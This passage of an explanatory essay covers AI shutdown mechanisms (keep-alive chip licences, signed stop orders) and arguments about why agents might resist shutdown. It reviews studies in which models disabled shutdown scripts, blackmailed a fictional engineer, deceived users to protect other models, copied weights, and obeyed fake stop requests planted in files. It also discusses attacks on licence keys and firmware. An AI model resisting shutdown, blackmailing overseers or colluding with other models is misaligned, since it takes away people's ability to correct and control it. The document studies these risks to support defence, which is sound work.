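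A machine that needs a keep-alive signal depends on people even if it has its own energy. Rosenfeld's weekly breakers apply the same principle to electricity, but a machine could replace that electricity with a generator or solar panel, neither of which can produce the valid signature a keep-alive signal needs. If the Galaxy 15 satellite had needed daily permission to transmit, its owner could have stopped its transmissions in about a day instead of more than eight months.

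Licences could also help stop a model that had spread to a thousand data centres, because one authority could refuse to renew the licences on all the chips running it. The authority would still need to know which chips those were, or be willing to cut off many customers who weren't running the model. Copies on old chips, or on the cheap television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, would be unaffected.

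### Failing on and failing off

If an ordinary switch fails, the machine usually stays on. If a keep-alive scheme fails, the machine usually goes off, though there are important exceptions:

| What goes wrong | Ordinary off-switch | Keep-alive signal |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody cuts the link to the machine | It stays on | It goes off |
| The authority's computers break down | It stays on | It goes off |
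| Nobody in charge is able to act | It stays on | It goes off, unless software renews the licence automatically |
| A thief steals the authority's key | The thief can turn machines off | The thief can keep machines on |
| Nobody realises that the AI is dangerous | It stays on | It stays on |

Automatic renewal would be hard to avoid in Nitzberg's version, because nobody is going to approve 1,440 messages a day. If software approves them all, the authority's staff have to notice a danger and intervene, as they would with an ordinary switch. As a compromise, people could approve each day's operation and let software issue that day's messages, but the daily approval could still become a habit, like Rosenfeld's weekly resets.

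For a training run, it is usually better for chips to shut off when their permission isn't renewed, since a mistaken stop wastes only some computing time. This is a much worse choice for a system that people rely on for emergency calls. A robot or driverless car would also need enough warning to sit down or park before its licence lapsed.

### Outages

The obvious objection is that a fault at the authority could stop every licensed chip in the world. Large computer systems do have central failures. OpenAI tested changes to its control plane (the software that manages its other machines) more thoroughly after one service disruption, and began work on a circuit breaker to prevent large unintended changes.

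Short licences make this worse. Suppose a training run uses 16,384 chips, as Meta's Llama 3 run did, and each chip needs a message every minute to renew its licence. That is about 23.6 million messages a day, so if one in a million gets lost, about 24 go missing daily. If each lost message stops a chip, and each stopped chip halts the run, the run halts about once an hour. By comparison, Meta's run had fewer than three GPU faults a day.

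Engineers could let a chip miss two messages and stop only when it misses a third. Randomly lost messages would then almost never stop the run, though a broken cable still would. A deliberate stop would take at most three minutes.

Longer licences keep chips running through outages such as broken cables, but they delay stopping a dangerous machine by about as long. If a chip renews a 24-hour licence every hour, it has 23 to 24 hours left when the authority's computers fail. It has the same time left when the authority decides to stop it, because in both cases the chip just receives no new licence.

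The best approach is probably to combine licences with stop orders. A chip with a 24-hour licence could also obey a signed stop command, which would shut it down within seconds of arriving. If an AI or its owner blocked the command, the licence would still run out within a day. Several separate licence servers, in different countries and on different software, would make accidental outages rarer.

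### Stolen keys and tampering

Anyone who steals the signing key can issue licences for ever. The usual protection is to split the key among several holders and require, for example, three of five to sign. If each holder had a 5 per cent chance of having their part stolen in a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of three or more parts being stolen would be about 0.1 per cent. The thefts might not be independent, since holders who bought the same equipment could all be exposed to the same flaw in it. The split also helps with outages, because licences can still be issued when two holders are out of action.

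After a theft, the chipmaker could send out an update with a new public key. Honest owners would install it, but an owner using forged licences would have a strong reason to refuse.

An attacker without a key could tamper with the chip, either by using a flaw in its firmware (its built-in software) to skip the check or by opening the chip and altering the circuit. A firmware flaw is more worrying because one discovery could unlock every chip of the same type, and an AI could exploit it without physically handling the chips. Physical attacks require equipment and skilled people. If each chip took an hour, one person would need about eight working years to unlock 16,384 of them.

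That would be a serious obstacle to a secret training run but a weak one to running a single stolen copy, because the 13 chips that hold a trillion-weight model would take less than two working days. Petrie admits that his firmware design is open to physical attack, though he thinks such attacks might be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. He and several colleagues have since proposed putting the chip and a separate processor that checks the rules inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, which would make both the attacks and the chips more expensive.

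### Chips already sold

No design for new chips affects the ones people already own. Petrie's proposal partly avoids this problem, because a chipmaker could deliver it as a firmware update to chips with fairly common security features. Public documentation suggests that Nvidia's H100 has them. Owners would still have to install the update, and they would get nothing in return for the restriction unless the update came with something they wanted, such as technical support or the right to buy more chips.

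Otherwise, people would have to wait for the old chips to become a small share of the world's AI computing capacity. If every new chip needed a licence and capacity doubled each year, unlicensed chips would make up half of the total after one year and about 3 per cent after five. But 3 per cent of a much larger total is still a lot of computing. The old chips would run existing models as well as before, and their price might rise because they needed no permission.

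### Chipmakers' opposition

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejects the idea. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any, because a kill switch would give hackers a target. He cited the Clipper chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages. Researchers found flaws in it.

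Reber is right that a universal control is a tempting target and that chip security has a poor record against determined attackers. The Clipper comparison is less apt. Clipper's best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users stop the government from decrypting their communications. The equivalent flaw here would let owners run their chips without a licence, not let hackers turn off other people's chips. A published licence check also differs from a secret back door because customers would know about it and experts could inspect it.

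The commercial objection is harder to answer. Days before Reber's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market. A foreign customer who fears a hidden switch is unlikely to want a disclosed one under American control, and may buy from a maker that leaves it out. The Center for a New American Security at least partly recognised this problem. According to Axios, it thinks countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the mechanism.

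Governments would also have to agree on who signs the licences. If a chip accepted a licence from any one of five governments, no government could use the scheme to switch off its rivals' computers, but all five would have to refuse before a dangerous system stopped. If a chip needed licences from all five, any one of them could stop a dangerous system, but it could also shut down the computers of every hospital and bank that used the same chips.

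## Why an agent might protect its power supply and its off-switch

A breaker, a stop order or an expiring licence works only if the AI system does not block it. Premise 4 of the case for cutting the power is that the system won't. The best-known reason to doubt this is that an agent can't pursue its goal while it is off, so almost any goal gives it some reason to stay on. The argument doesn't require the agent to be conscious or afraid. "Want" and "prefer" describe only how it chooses between actions, as when people say that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

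### From chess to coffee

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, used the word "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". Self-protection is one of them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) illustrates it with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. Roboticists often reassure nervous onlookers by saying "We can always unplug it!", but this robot would win no more games if unplugged, so it gives that future a very low value and tries to prevent it. If it expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its goal counts against murder.

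In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) notes that the argument fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but thinks these goals don't matter for most real systems.

Nick Bostrom generalized the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His first example is self-preservation. An agent that places no value on survival for its own sake still has a reason to preserve itself if its goal extends some way into the future and it is more likely to achieve that goal if it is still around.

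Bostrom adds that software able to copy itself need not care much about any particular body or computer. An agent like that might let people unplug one server if a copy elsewhere had the same goal. But it would also have a reason to make that copy, so it could still be hard to stop.

Stuart Russell sums up this argument in a joke about a robot fetching coffee, and in his lecture slides the robot concludes that it must disable its off-switch. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Russell (2016) criticizes people who propose switching dangerous machines off for talking as if superintelligent machines were "too stupid to think of that possibility".

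### Electricity as a resource and as a lever

An agent has two reasons to care about its electricity. The first is that more electricity can help it achieve its goals. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists free energy (energy available to do work) with space, time and matter as resources that help with almost any goal. A chess robot, for example, could use extra electricity to search more moves, even if nobody ever threatened to unplug it. The second reason is that whoever controls the supply can stop the agent.

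An agent might protect its power supply because it needs electricity or because it wants to avoid being switched off, and these reasons can lead to different behaviour. An agent that needed electricity only as a resource would do well with a cheap, reliable grid connection. An agent that expected people to cut the supply might prefer its own generator, even if the power cost more and it already had plenty. If its chips also needed a signed keep-alive signal to run, it would have a reason to steal the signing key.

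Equipment that gives a data centre more power often also makes it harder to switch off. A generator, for example, could keep it running if the utility cut its supply. If an AI system that helped run the data centre recommended buying a generator, the owners could not tell from the recommendation alone whether the system was protecting the customers' service or itself.

An agent's need for electricity can also restrain it, as Rosenfeld hopes his breakers would. But Bostrom warns against relying on such restraint, because an agent that cooperates only while doing so serves its goal would stop cooperating when circumstances changed.

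### A worked case

Suppose finishing a task is worth 1 to an agent and not finishing it is worth 0. The agent thinks there is a 0.3 probability that someone will press its off-button before it finishes. It can disable the button at a cost of 0.05, perhaps in time or computing power. The expected utility of each choice is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up:

- Leave the button alone: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7
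- Disable the button: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

The agent disables the button. More generally, if the task is worth V, the probability of a press is p and disabling costs c, it disables the button whenever

p × V > c

Several changes would reverse the choice. Each row below makes one change to the original example.

| Change | Leave it alone | Disable it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.95 | Disable |
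| Disabling the button costs 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Leave |
| The probability of a press is only 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Leave |
| People have a 0.30 chance of catching the attempt and stopping the agent another way | 0.70 | 0.65 | Leave |
| If people stop this agent, a copy has a 0.90 chance of finishing the task | 0.97 | 0.95 | Leave |
| The agent counts defying people as a loss of 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Leave |
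| People press only when finishing the task would be worth −1 to the agent | 0.70 | 0.35 | Leave |

In the last row, an agent that disables the button also finishes the task in the cases where finishing is worth −1 to it. Its expected payoff is then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) − 0.05 = 0.35, which is less than it would get by letting people stop it.

The value of the task matters too. If the task were worth 1,000 and disabling the button still reduced the payoff by 0.05, disabling it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of a press exceeded one in 20,000. A fixed penalty, or a fixed dislike of defying people, may therefore deter an agent with a modest task but not one with far more to gain.

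The risk of being caught is a better deterrent, because what the agent stands to lose grows with the value of the task. If tampering is at least as likely to get the agent stopped as leaving the off-switch alone, the agent gains nothing by tampering, however much the task is worth. This is a good reason to have a second off-switch that the agent can't reach, and people who would notice an attack on the first. Engineers can arrange both without knowing the agent's goal.

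### LeCun's objection

Some sceptics think the worry that an AI would protect itself from being switched off confuses machines with animals. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never needed to evolve and so never developed a survival instinct. In a passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, LeCun concludes that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled". A more recent sceptic, Boudry (2026), illustrates the fear in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)* with HAL, the film computer that pleads for its life while an astronaut disconnects it.

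LeCun and Russell argued about this publicly in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell replied with a toy example, which *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes. An agent gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human has some probability, "however small", of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee includes pressing that button, even though nobody gave the agent a survival instinct.

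Russell is right that the lack of a survival instinct doesn't settle the matter, and Bostrom had already granted that an AI system need not value its own survival. But the agent in the toy example would act on a chance of shutdown "however small" only because pressing the button carries no penalty. If the penalty were 0.05 and the task were worth 1, the agent would ignore any chance of shutdown below 5 per cent. The example proves that an ordinary goal can give an agent a reason to interfere, but leaves open whether that reason would outweigh the penalty.

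LeCun answered that the robot has no reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. That is correct for errands, but an agent that manages a company's supplies has a task with no end. He also thought people would have to be extraordinarily foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. This is fairly close to Omohundro's view, since the drives Omohundro describes are tendencies that designers can counteract, but the two disagree about how hard that is.

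The evolutionary argument would also weaken if copies of AI models spread from machine to machine. Copies that happened to avoid deletion would keep running, and later copies would come from them. This crude form of natural selection could favour evasive behaviour that nobody had designed.

### Gallow on what is useful and what is worth doing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow raises a more technical objection in *Instrumental Divergence*, which separates two claims that Bostrom conflates. Survival may be useful to an agent without being worth the agent's while to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many of his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Similarly, an agent asked to fetch milk from a shop as soon as possible would only keep its owner waiting if it stopped to gather resources first.

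Gallow then asks what an agent would do if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds that in a single choice between any two actions, it is as likely to prefer one as the other, so he sees no better than even odds that it would choose to protect its survival. He finds weaker biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. The last bias may sometimes favour staying on, though Gallow warns that it differs from protecting one's life.

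Sharadin (2024) goes further, analyzing what it means to promote a goal and concluding that instrumental convergence gives people no reason to be scared.

The best reply to Gallow is that developers train agents to finish jobs rather than picking their goals at random, and jobs take time. If a job runs until Friday and somebody switches the agent off on Wednesday, the agent fails, whatever else it might have wanted. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes essentially this reply. If a goal takes time to achieve, Clark argues, an early shutdown lowers the agent's success by definition. Clark also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. That seems the fairest conclusion. Gallow's random desires are a poor model of a trained agent, but his point about downsides still holds, as the table also shows.

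### Thornley's button

The worked case assumes that the agent adds up expected utilities. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how much of the problem remains under weaker assumptions. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses its button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He notes that an agent could defeat the button indirectly, for example by blocking people's access to its power source.

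In his setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it. Each option gives a different probability that the button gets pressed, for example 30 per cent if the agent leaves it alone, 5 per cent if it tries to prevent the pressing and 90 per cent if it tries to cause it. The choice changes only these probabilities. It does not affect how well things go afterwards, whether or not the button is pressed.

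Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, and judges an action by what it expects to happen next.
- It doesn't mind in itself whether it has tried to interfere with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't care when probability moves from one to the other.
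- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- If it prefers one prospect to another, it prefers a higher chance of the better one.

By his first theorem, the agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed. If it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed, it will reliably try to get it pressed.

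Under these assumptions, an agent has a 70 per cent chance of staying on if it leaves the button alone, 95 per cent if it prevents the pressing and 10 per cent if it causes the pressing. An agent that prefers to keep running therefore chooses prevention. An agent that prefers to be off causes the pressing, which gives it a 90 per cent chance of being switched off. This preference is also a problem, because the agent may do no useful work, or may misbehave until somebody presses the button.

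The theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference either way. Thornley's second theorem shows why such agents are hard to make if their preferences are complete, meaning that for any two prospects the agent either prefers one or finds them exactly equal. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can discover between zero and five in either a short run, which ends in an early shutdown, or a long one. That makes 36 pairs of one short run and one long run. If the agent finds three facts in a short run exactly as good as three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so there are at most six ties. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, the agent cares whether it shuts down early.

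The third theorem, unlike the first, accounts for what an agent must give up to interfere with its off-switch. It applies to patient agents, which will give up something now to get more later. Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today. If it would otherwise certainly be shut down tonight, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. A more patient agent would give up more. Thornley concludes that patience makes an agent both more useful and more willing to sacrifice something to interfere with its off-switch.

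The theorem does not show that a patient agent will prevent shutdown no matter how much it must give up to do so. Suppose shutdown were only 30 per cent likely and the agent maximised the total number of facts it expected to find. It would leave the button alone, because that would yield 50 + 0.7 × 101, or about 121 facts on average, while preventing shutdown would yield 101.

Developers could try to make the third of the six assumptions false by training an agent to dislike interfering. Thornley worries that the agent might learn to avoid only the tricks its trainers thought of, and still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. Thornley also worries that the dislike might be strong enough in training but too weak when the agent meets an exceptionally good opportunity, as the task worth 1,000 illustrates.

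Thornley uses his assumptions as a list of places to look for a solution, since an agent that is certain not to interfere must violate at least one of them. His own proposal gives up completeness.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts Thornley's mathematics but disputes what people infer from it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) focuses on cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe (extinction or something comparably permanent) and people have asked it to stop. He thinks the existing arguments need substantial extra assumptions to show that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would shut down in those cases.

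#### Agents with several goals

Omohundro's robot cares only about chess, but a real agent may have many goals, including respect for people's wishes and concern for their welfare. Staying on might help with one goal and interfere with another, so the agent won't necessarily try to survive just because survival is useful for one of them. Predicting whether it will requires knowing its goals and how much weight each has.

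In the worked case, an agent that counted defiance as a loss of 0.30 left the button alone. That is a strong objection to the claim that shutdown resistance is inevitable, but it holds only if the loss is large enough relative to the value of the task. If the task were worth 10, the same agent would get 10 − 0.05 − 0.30 = 9.65 by disabling the button and 7 by leaving it alone.

An agent that cares about people's welfare may protect them less than one that respects their wishes. Clark points out that an agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare could not sensibly kill everyone, but it could still persuade or flatter the few people able to override it, or make itself indispensable, so that they kept their authority but never used it. If it added up welfare across the population, any harm to those few would barely change the total, since 80 overseers are a hundred-millionth of eight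 billion people. An agent that respected people's wishes would have a reason not to do this, provided it counted manipulation as disrespect. Clark also makes an exception for agents that are unsure of their goal, or that expect human oversight to correct their mistakes.

#### When catastrophe would follow

Thorstad also argues that a general reason to survive doesn't show that an agent would resist shutdown when staying on would cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe would badly set back many goals. An agent that runs a hospital needs patients, and one that cares at all about people would normally prefer its own shutdown to their extinction. To conclude that an agent would resist anyway, one has to assume that it places no value on what the catastrophe would destroy, or that it values something else more.

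Bostrom's agent that calculates the digits of pi fits that assumption, but Thorstad can fairly ask why anyone should expect a real system to resemble it. A better reply is that an agent may not know or believe that it is about to cause a catastrophe. People could see a danger the agent has missed, and the agent could conclude that they are mistaken.

Resisting shutdown in harmless cases could also have serious consequences later. Suppose an agent copies itself to other computers so that a routine shutdown won't interrupt its work. Thorstad doesn't discuss cases like this, where no catastrophe is expected. But if the agent's behaviour became dangerous a month later, people would have many more machines to find and switch off.

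#### What changes when people ask

Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem deals with what an agent prefers in general, whereas the dangerous cases involve an agent that people have asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which generally prefers to eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but prefers to drop them, and does, when he tells it to.

He therefore adds an earlier stage to Thornley's setting, where a human may request a shutdown. A request could change the agent's choice in two ways.

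First, the request can change the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent values success at 1 and a disaster at −100. Before the request, it puts the chance of disaster at 0.1 per cent, so continuing is worth 0.999 − 0.1, or about 0.9. After an emphatic warning, it raises that chance to 5 per cent, and continuing is worth 0.95 − 5, or −4.05. Being off is worth 0, so the agent now prefers to be off. Thornley's theorem still applies, but it now implies that the agent will help to bring about the shutdown. Thorstad doesn't object to this when the alternative is a catastrophe.

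The second way is to change what the agent's actions mean. An agent that respects people's wishes will see a difference between disabling a button that nobody has mentioned and disabling it after people have told the agent to stop. This violates Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button.

One reply is that both depend on the agent caring about the disaster or about people's wishes, and that the first also depends on the agent trusting people's judgement. Thorstad agrees that these are the assumptions to argue about. Thornley argues that it is hard to create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes disobeys might still heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe, just as his dog sometimes disobeys him but has no intention of eating him.

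Thorstad has a harder problem with what an agent does before anyone asks it to shut down. An agent that always obeyed shutdown requests might hide its behaviour so that no request came. Thorstad's definition of a safe agent rules this out in catastrophic cases, but a preference for obeying requests doesn't guarantee that an agent meets the definition. His point about beliefs handles this problem better, because an agent that treats a request as evidence of danger has a reason to want to hear it, just as a driver has a reason to want a working warning light.

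#### Goals that training leaves open

Thorstad also criticises a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, who study an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of the goals that would have performed perfectly in training. Some of these goals would lead it to shut down in the new situation. But for each of them, there is another goal that swaps the reward for being off with the reward for some other state the agent could keep returning to. An agent with this other goal would stay on if it cared enough about the distant future. Both goals did equally well in training, so they are equally likely. The chance of shutdown is therefore at most one in two if one such state is available, and at most about one in ten if there are nine.

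Thorstad objects to the assumption of equal odds. A person who has never seen an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it, and the many possible ways to misuse a snake don't make that person likely to steal one. Current AI systems also apply what they have learned from familiar cases to new ones, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent that has learned to honour ordinary shutdown requests may also honour an unusual one.

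He is probably right that equal odds are a poor description of modern models. But he acknowledges that their behaviour in new situations is imperfect, and an agent that had learned to accept routine shutdowns might never have faced one that threatened a goal it valued highly. How far its acceptance would extend to such cases depends on the model and how it was trained, so experiments are needed to find out.

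## How current models behave when told they will be shut down

In most tests of shutdown resistance, researchers give a language model a job and then let it learn that someone is about to switch it off. Several leading models have interfered with the shutdown in more than half of trials, but adding a sentence or two of instruction often changes the result completely.

### Maths problems with a shutdown warning

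The best-known experiment is in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research. They gave 13 leading models maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time by running a command. Partway through, they told the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. To comply, it had to make the request anyway. If it answered later problems, it had avoided the shutdown, and the researchers counted this as resistance.

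In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad reviews an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to comply even if this interfered with its task, it resisted in 67 per cent of trials. Its rate fell to 2 per cent only when they wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

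Thorstad finds the high initial rates unsurprising, because the models had a job to finish and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. He adds that the persistent resistance came largely from one model out of 13, and that nobody would have been hurt whatever the models did. He also argues that one study of one task can't support a broad conclusion. These are good reasons not to infer that a model would resist shutdown during a catastrophe. The initial rates still matter, because people who give an agent a job will often say nothing about shutdown.

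Newer models have produced similar results. In October 2026 the Beijing group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had just become the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many models. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when Fangcun only warned it of the shutdown, but in 2 per cent when Fangcun told it to allow shutdown, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

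Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned but could not alter, covers a related model. The model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of the relevant cases without guardrails (extra protections around it) and in 12 per cent with them. DeepSeek releases the weights openly, so users can run the model without the guardrails.

### Confusion, unfinished work or self-preservation

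Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thought the models might simply be unsure which instruction to follow. The user had asked for solutions to the maths problems, and the shutdown would prevent the model from giving them. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each of five versions.

| What the researchers told the model | How often it complied at once |
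|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown until the warning | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after it has finished the task | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except an immediate request for the next task as non-compliance, including attempts to hand in answers early or save them. The 7 per cent compliance rate therefore does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93 per cent of trials. Sometimes the model did nothing, treating this as the way to accept a shutdown, so the third version also explained how to comply.

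OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied with the clarified instructions in all 500 trials of each version. This is strong evidence that failures are rare, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. The researchers don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. They also tried Palisade's clarified instructions in their own test and found them less effective. They did not test Grok 4, the model that had been hardest to persuade.

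Thorstad takes the message about wiping and replacement as a reason for the shutdown, and thinks giving a reason helped. Rajamanoharan and Nanda included it to provoke any survival instinct the model might have. Compliance was already 100 per cent without the message, so the test can't show whether the message would help by itself, only that adding it did not bring the resistance back.

Three explanations of the resistance make different predictions about these tests:

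| Explanation | Clear order to put shutdown first | Shutdown after the task | Threat of wiping |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure which instruction matters more | Complies | Complies | Makes no difference |
| The model gives priority to finishing its task | May resist | Complies | Makes no difference |
| The model values its own survival | May resist | May resist | Increases resistance |
| *What Gemini 2.5 Pro did* | *Complied* | *Complied* | *Made no difference* |

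The results are some evidence against the survival explanation, though a model with a weak preference for survival and a stronger one for obeying instructions could have behaved the same way. They don't clearly show whether the behavior came from confusion or a strong push to finish the task. Schlatter and colleagues also attribute the behavior to incomplete tasks in the title of their 2026 paper, so the two teams disagree less than headlines about a survival instinct might suggest.

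A commenter on the Google DeepMind post argues that "ambiguity" understates the result. In the commenter's view, the models reasoned that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but then complied because explicit instructions took priority. A developer can forbid one unwanted shortcut in the prompt, but can't list them all. Someone replying from the research side distinguishes between resistance caused by a particular task and a general tendency towards self-protection produced by training, and sees no evidence here of the general tendency.

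The commenter is right that an agent doesn't need a survival instinct to be hard to switch off, but the source of the resistance affects how easily people can reduce it. If it comes from the task, whoever writes the instructions can reduce it by adding a sentence, as these tests show, but that might not work if it came from training. A malicious user could also leave the sentence out or tell the model to resist.

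### Blackmail, and models that protect other models

A model can also resist by pressuring the person who intends to switch it off. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to fictional company emails implying that an engineer was about to replace it with a new AI system and was having an affair. Anthropic reported, in a passage Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*, that the model often attempted blackmail, threatening to expose the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement.

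Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in similar fictional companies. The models had harmless business goals, could send emails without approval and could read sensitive information. Some faced replacement, while others had a goal that now conflicted with the company's plans. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reports Anthropic's main finding, that models from every developer acted against the company in at least some cases when they had no other way to avoid replacement or achieve their goal. *Agentic Misalignment Threat File* (Sluijs, 2026) puts the highest blackmail rate at 96 out of 100 runs.

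That figure is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in a real office. Anthropic wrote the story so that the threat and the damaging secret arrived together and the model had few other options. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that Anthropic also said it had not seen such behaviour in real use of Claude. However, unclear instructions are a less convincing explanation here than in the maths test, because some models went ahead even when explicitly told not to do such things.

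Blackmail can also prevent a shutdown even when the hardware is good. The sealed device that Ernest Davis wants to put inside a robot may be impossible for an AI to reach, but somebody has to send the signal, and a threat could persuade that person not to. This would be harder if two people had to know about a planned shutdown and either could carry it out.

In spring 2026, researchers at the University of California's Berkeley and Santa Cruz campuses tested whether AI models would shut each other down. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, a task that would lead to another model being shut down. According to Rogelberg, all seven took steps to protect the other model. Across the experiments, the researchers saw models deceive users, disable the shutdown, pretend to share the users' aims and copy the other model's weights elsewhere.

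The models were not in danger themselves, and their assigned task called for the shutdown, so neither self-preservation nor eagerness to finish the job explains this behaviour well. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people protect one another, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. Some of the behaviour may have a more ordinary cause, such as caution about deleting something that nobody can restore. Caution could explain a refusal, but it is a poor explanation for deceiving the user.

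The result matters for systems in which one AI watches another. OpenAI's Control Room, for example, relies partly on a monitoring model to pause jobs that look dangerous. If that model tended to avoid stopping other models, it might not raise the alarm, and a mechanism that can stop a job in 35 seconds would not be triggered. The researchers similarly warn that agents might fail to report faults or recommend a shutdown. Having simple software or a human review some of the same activity can reduce this risk.

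### Stop requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) used records of ordinary programming work instead of invented crises. The researchers cut each record off partway through, inserted a request to stop and asked a model to continue from there. They took 50 records from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software bugs to fix), Terminal-Bench 2 (tasks for an agent typing commands) and SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents).

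The team wrote six requests, including a plain instruction to stop, a notice that the task had been cancelled and a warning that the agent had nearly used up its token budget. They tested each request on seven models, at ten sampled positions in each of 150 records per model, for a total of 63,000 tests.

An agent has good reason to doubt a request to stop, because an attacker could have planted it. The researchers therefore let the models check whether a request carried a trusted operator's signature, as a chip might check a signed stop command. A model could stop, postpone, refuse or ask for the check. The researchers counted postponing, refusing or carrying on with the work as non-compliance.

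Across the seven models, non-compliance was 0.8 per cent on SWE-bench, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 per cent on SWE-chat, far below the rates in the maths test. Even a low rate can be a problem when there are many agents. If the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem had GPT-5.6 Sol's Terminal-Bench rate of 0.3 per cent, about 30 of them would carry on after a request to stop.

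The team also ran the tests without signatures and separately hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents had to read. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Disobeyed a real request, with signature check | Disobeyed a real request, without check | Obeyed a fake request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
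| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Claude Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned shutdown requests but none of those it could verify. When models had no way to verify requests, those that stopped most readily for their operators also tended to stop for an impostor. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, obeyed most of the fake requests. Signatures are therefore worth having even for a model that never resists, because without them an attacker could stop a company's agents by leaving a sentence in a file.

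In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off, in which models that were easy to stop were usually also easy to exploit. They tested 12 models with two instructions. The instruction to act and accept a lower payoff measured how easy a model was to exploit, and the instruction to wait and give up a higher payoff measured how easy it was to stop. Seven models mostly obeyed both instructions, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 would stop on request without also being easy to exploit.

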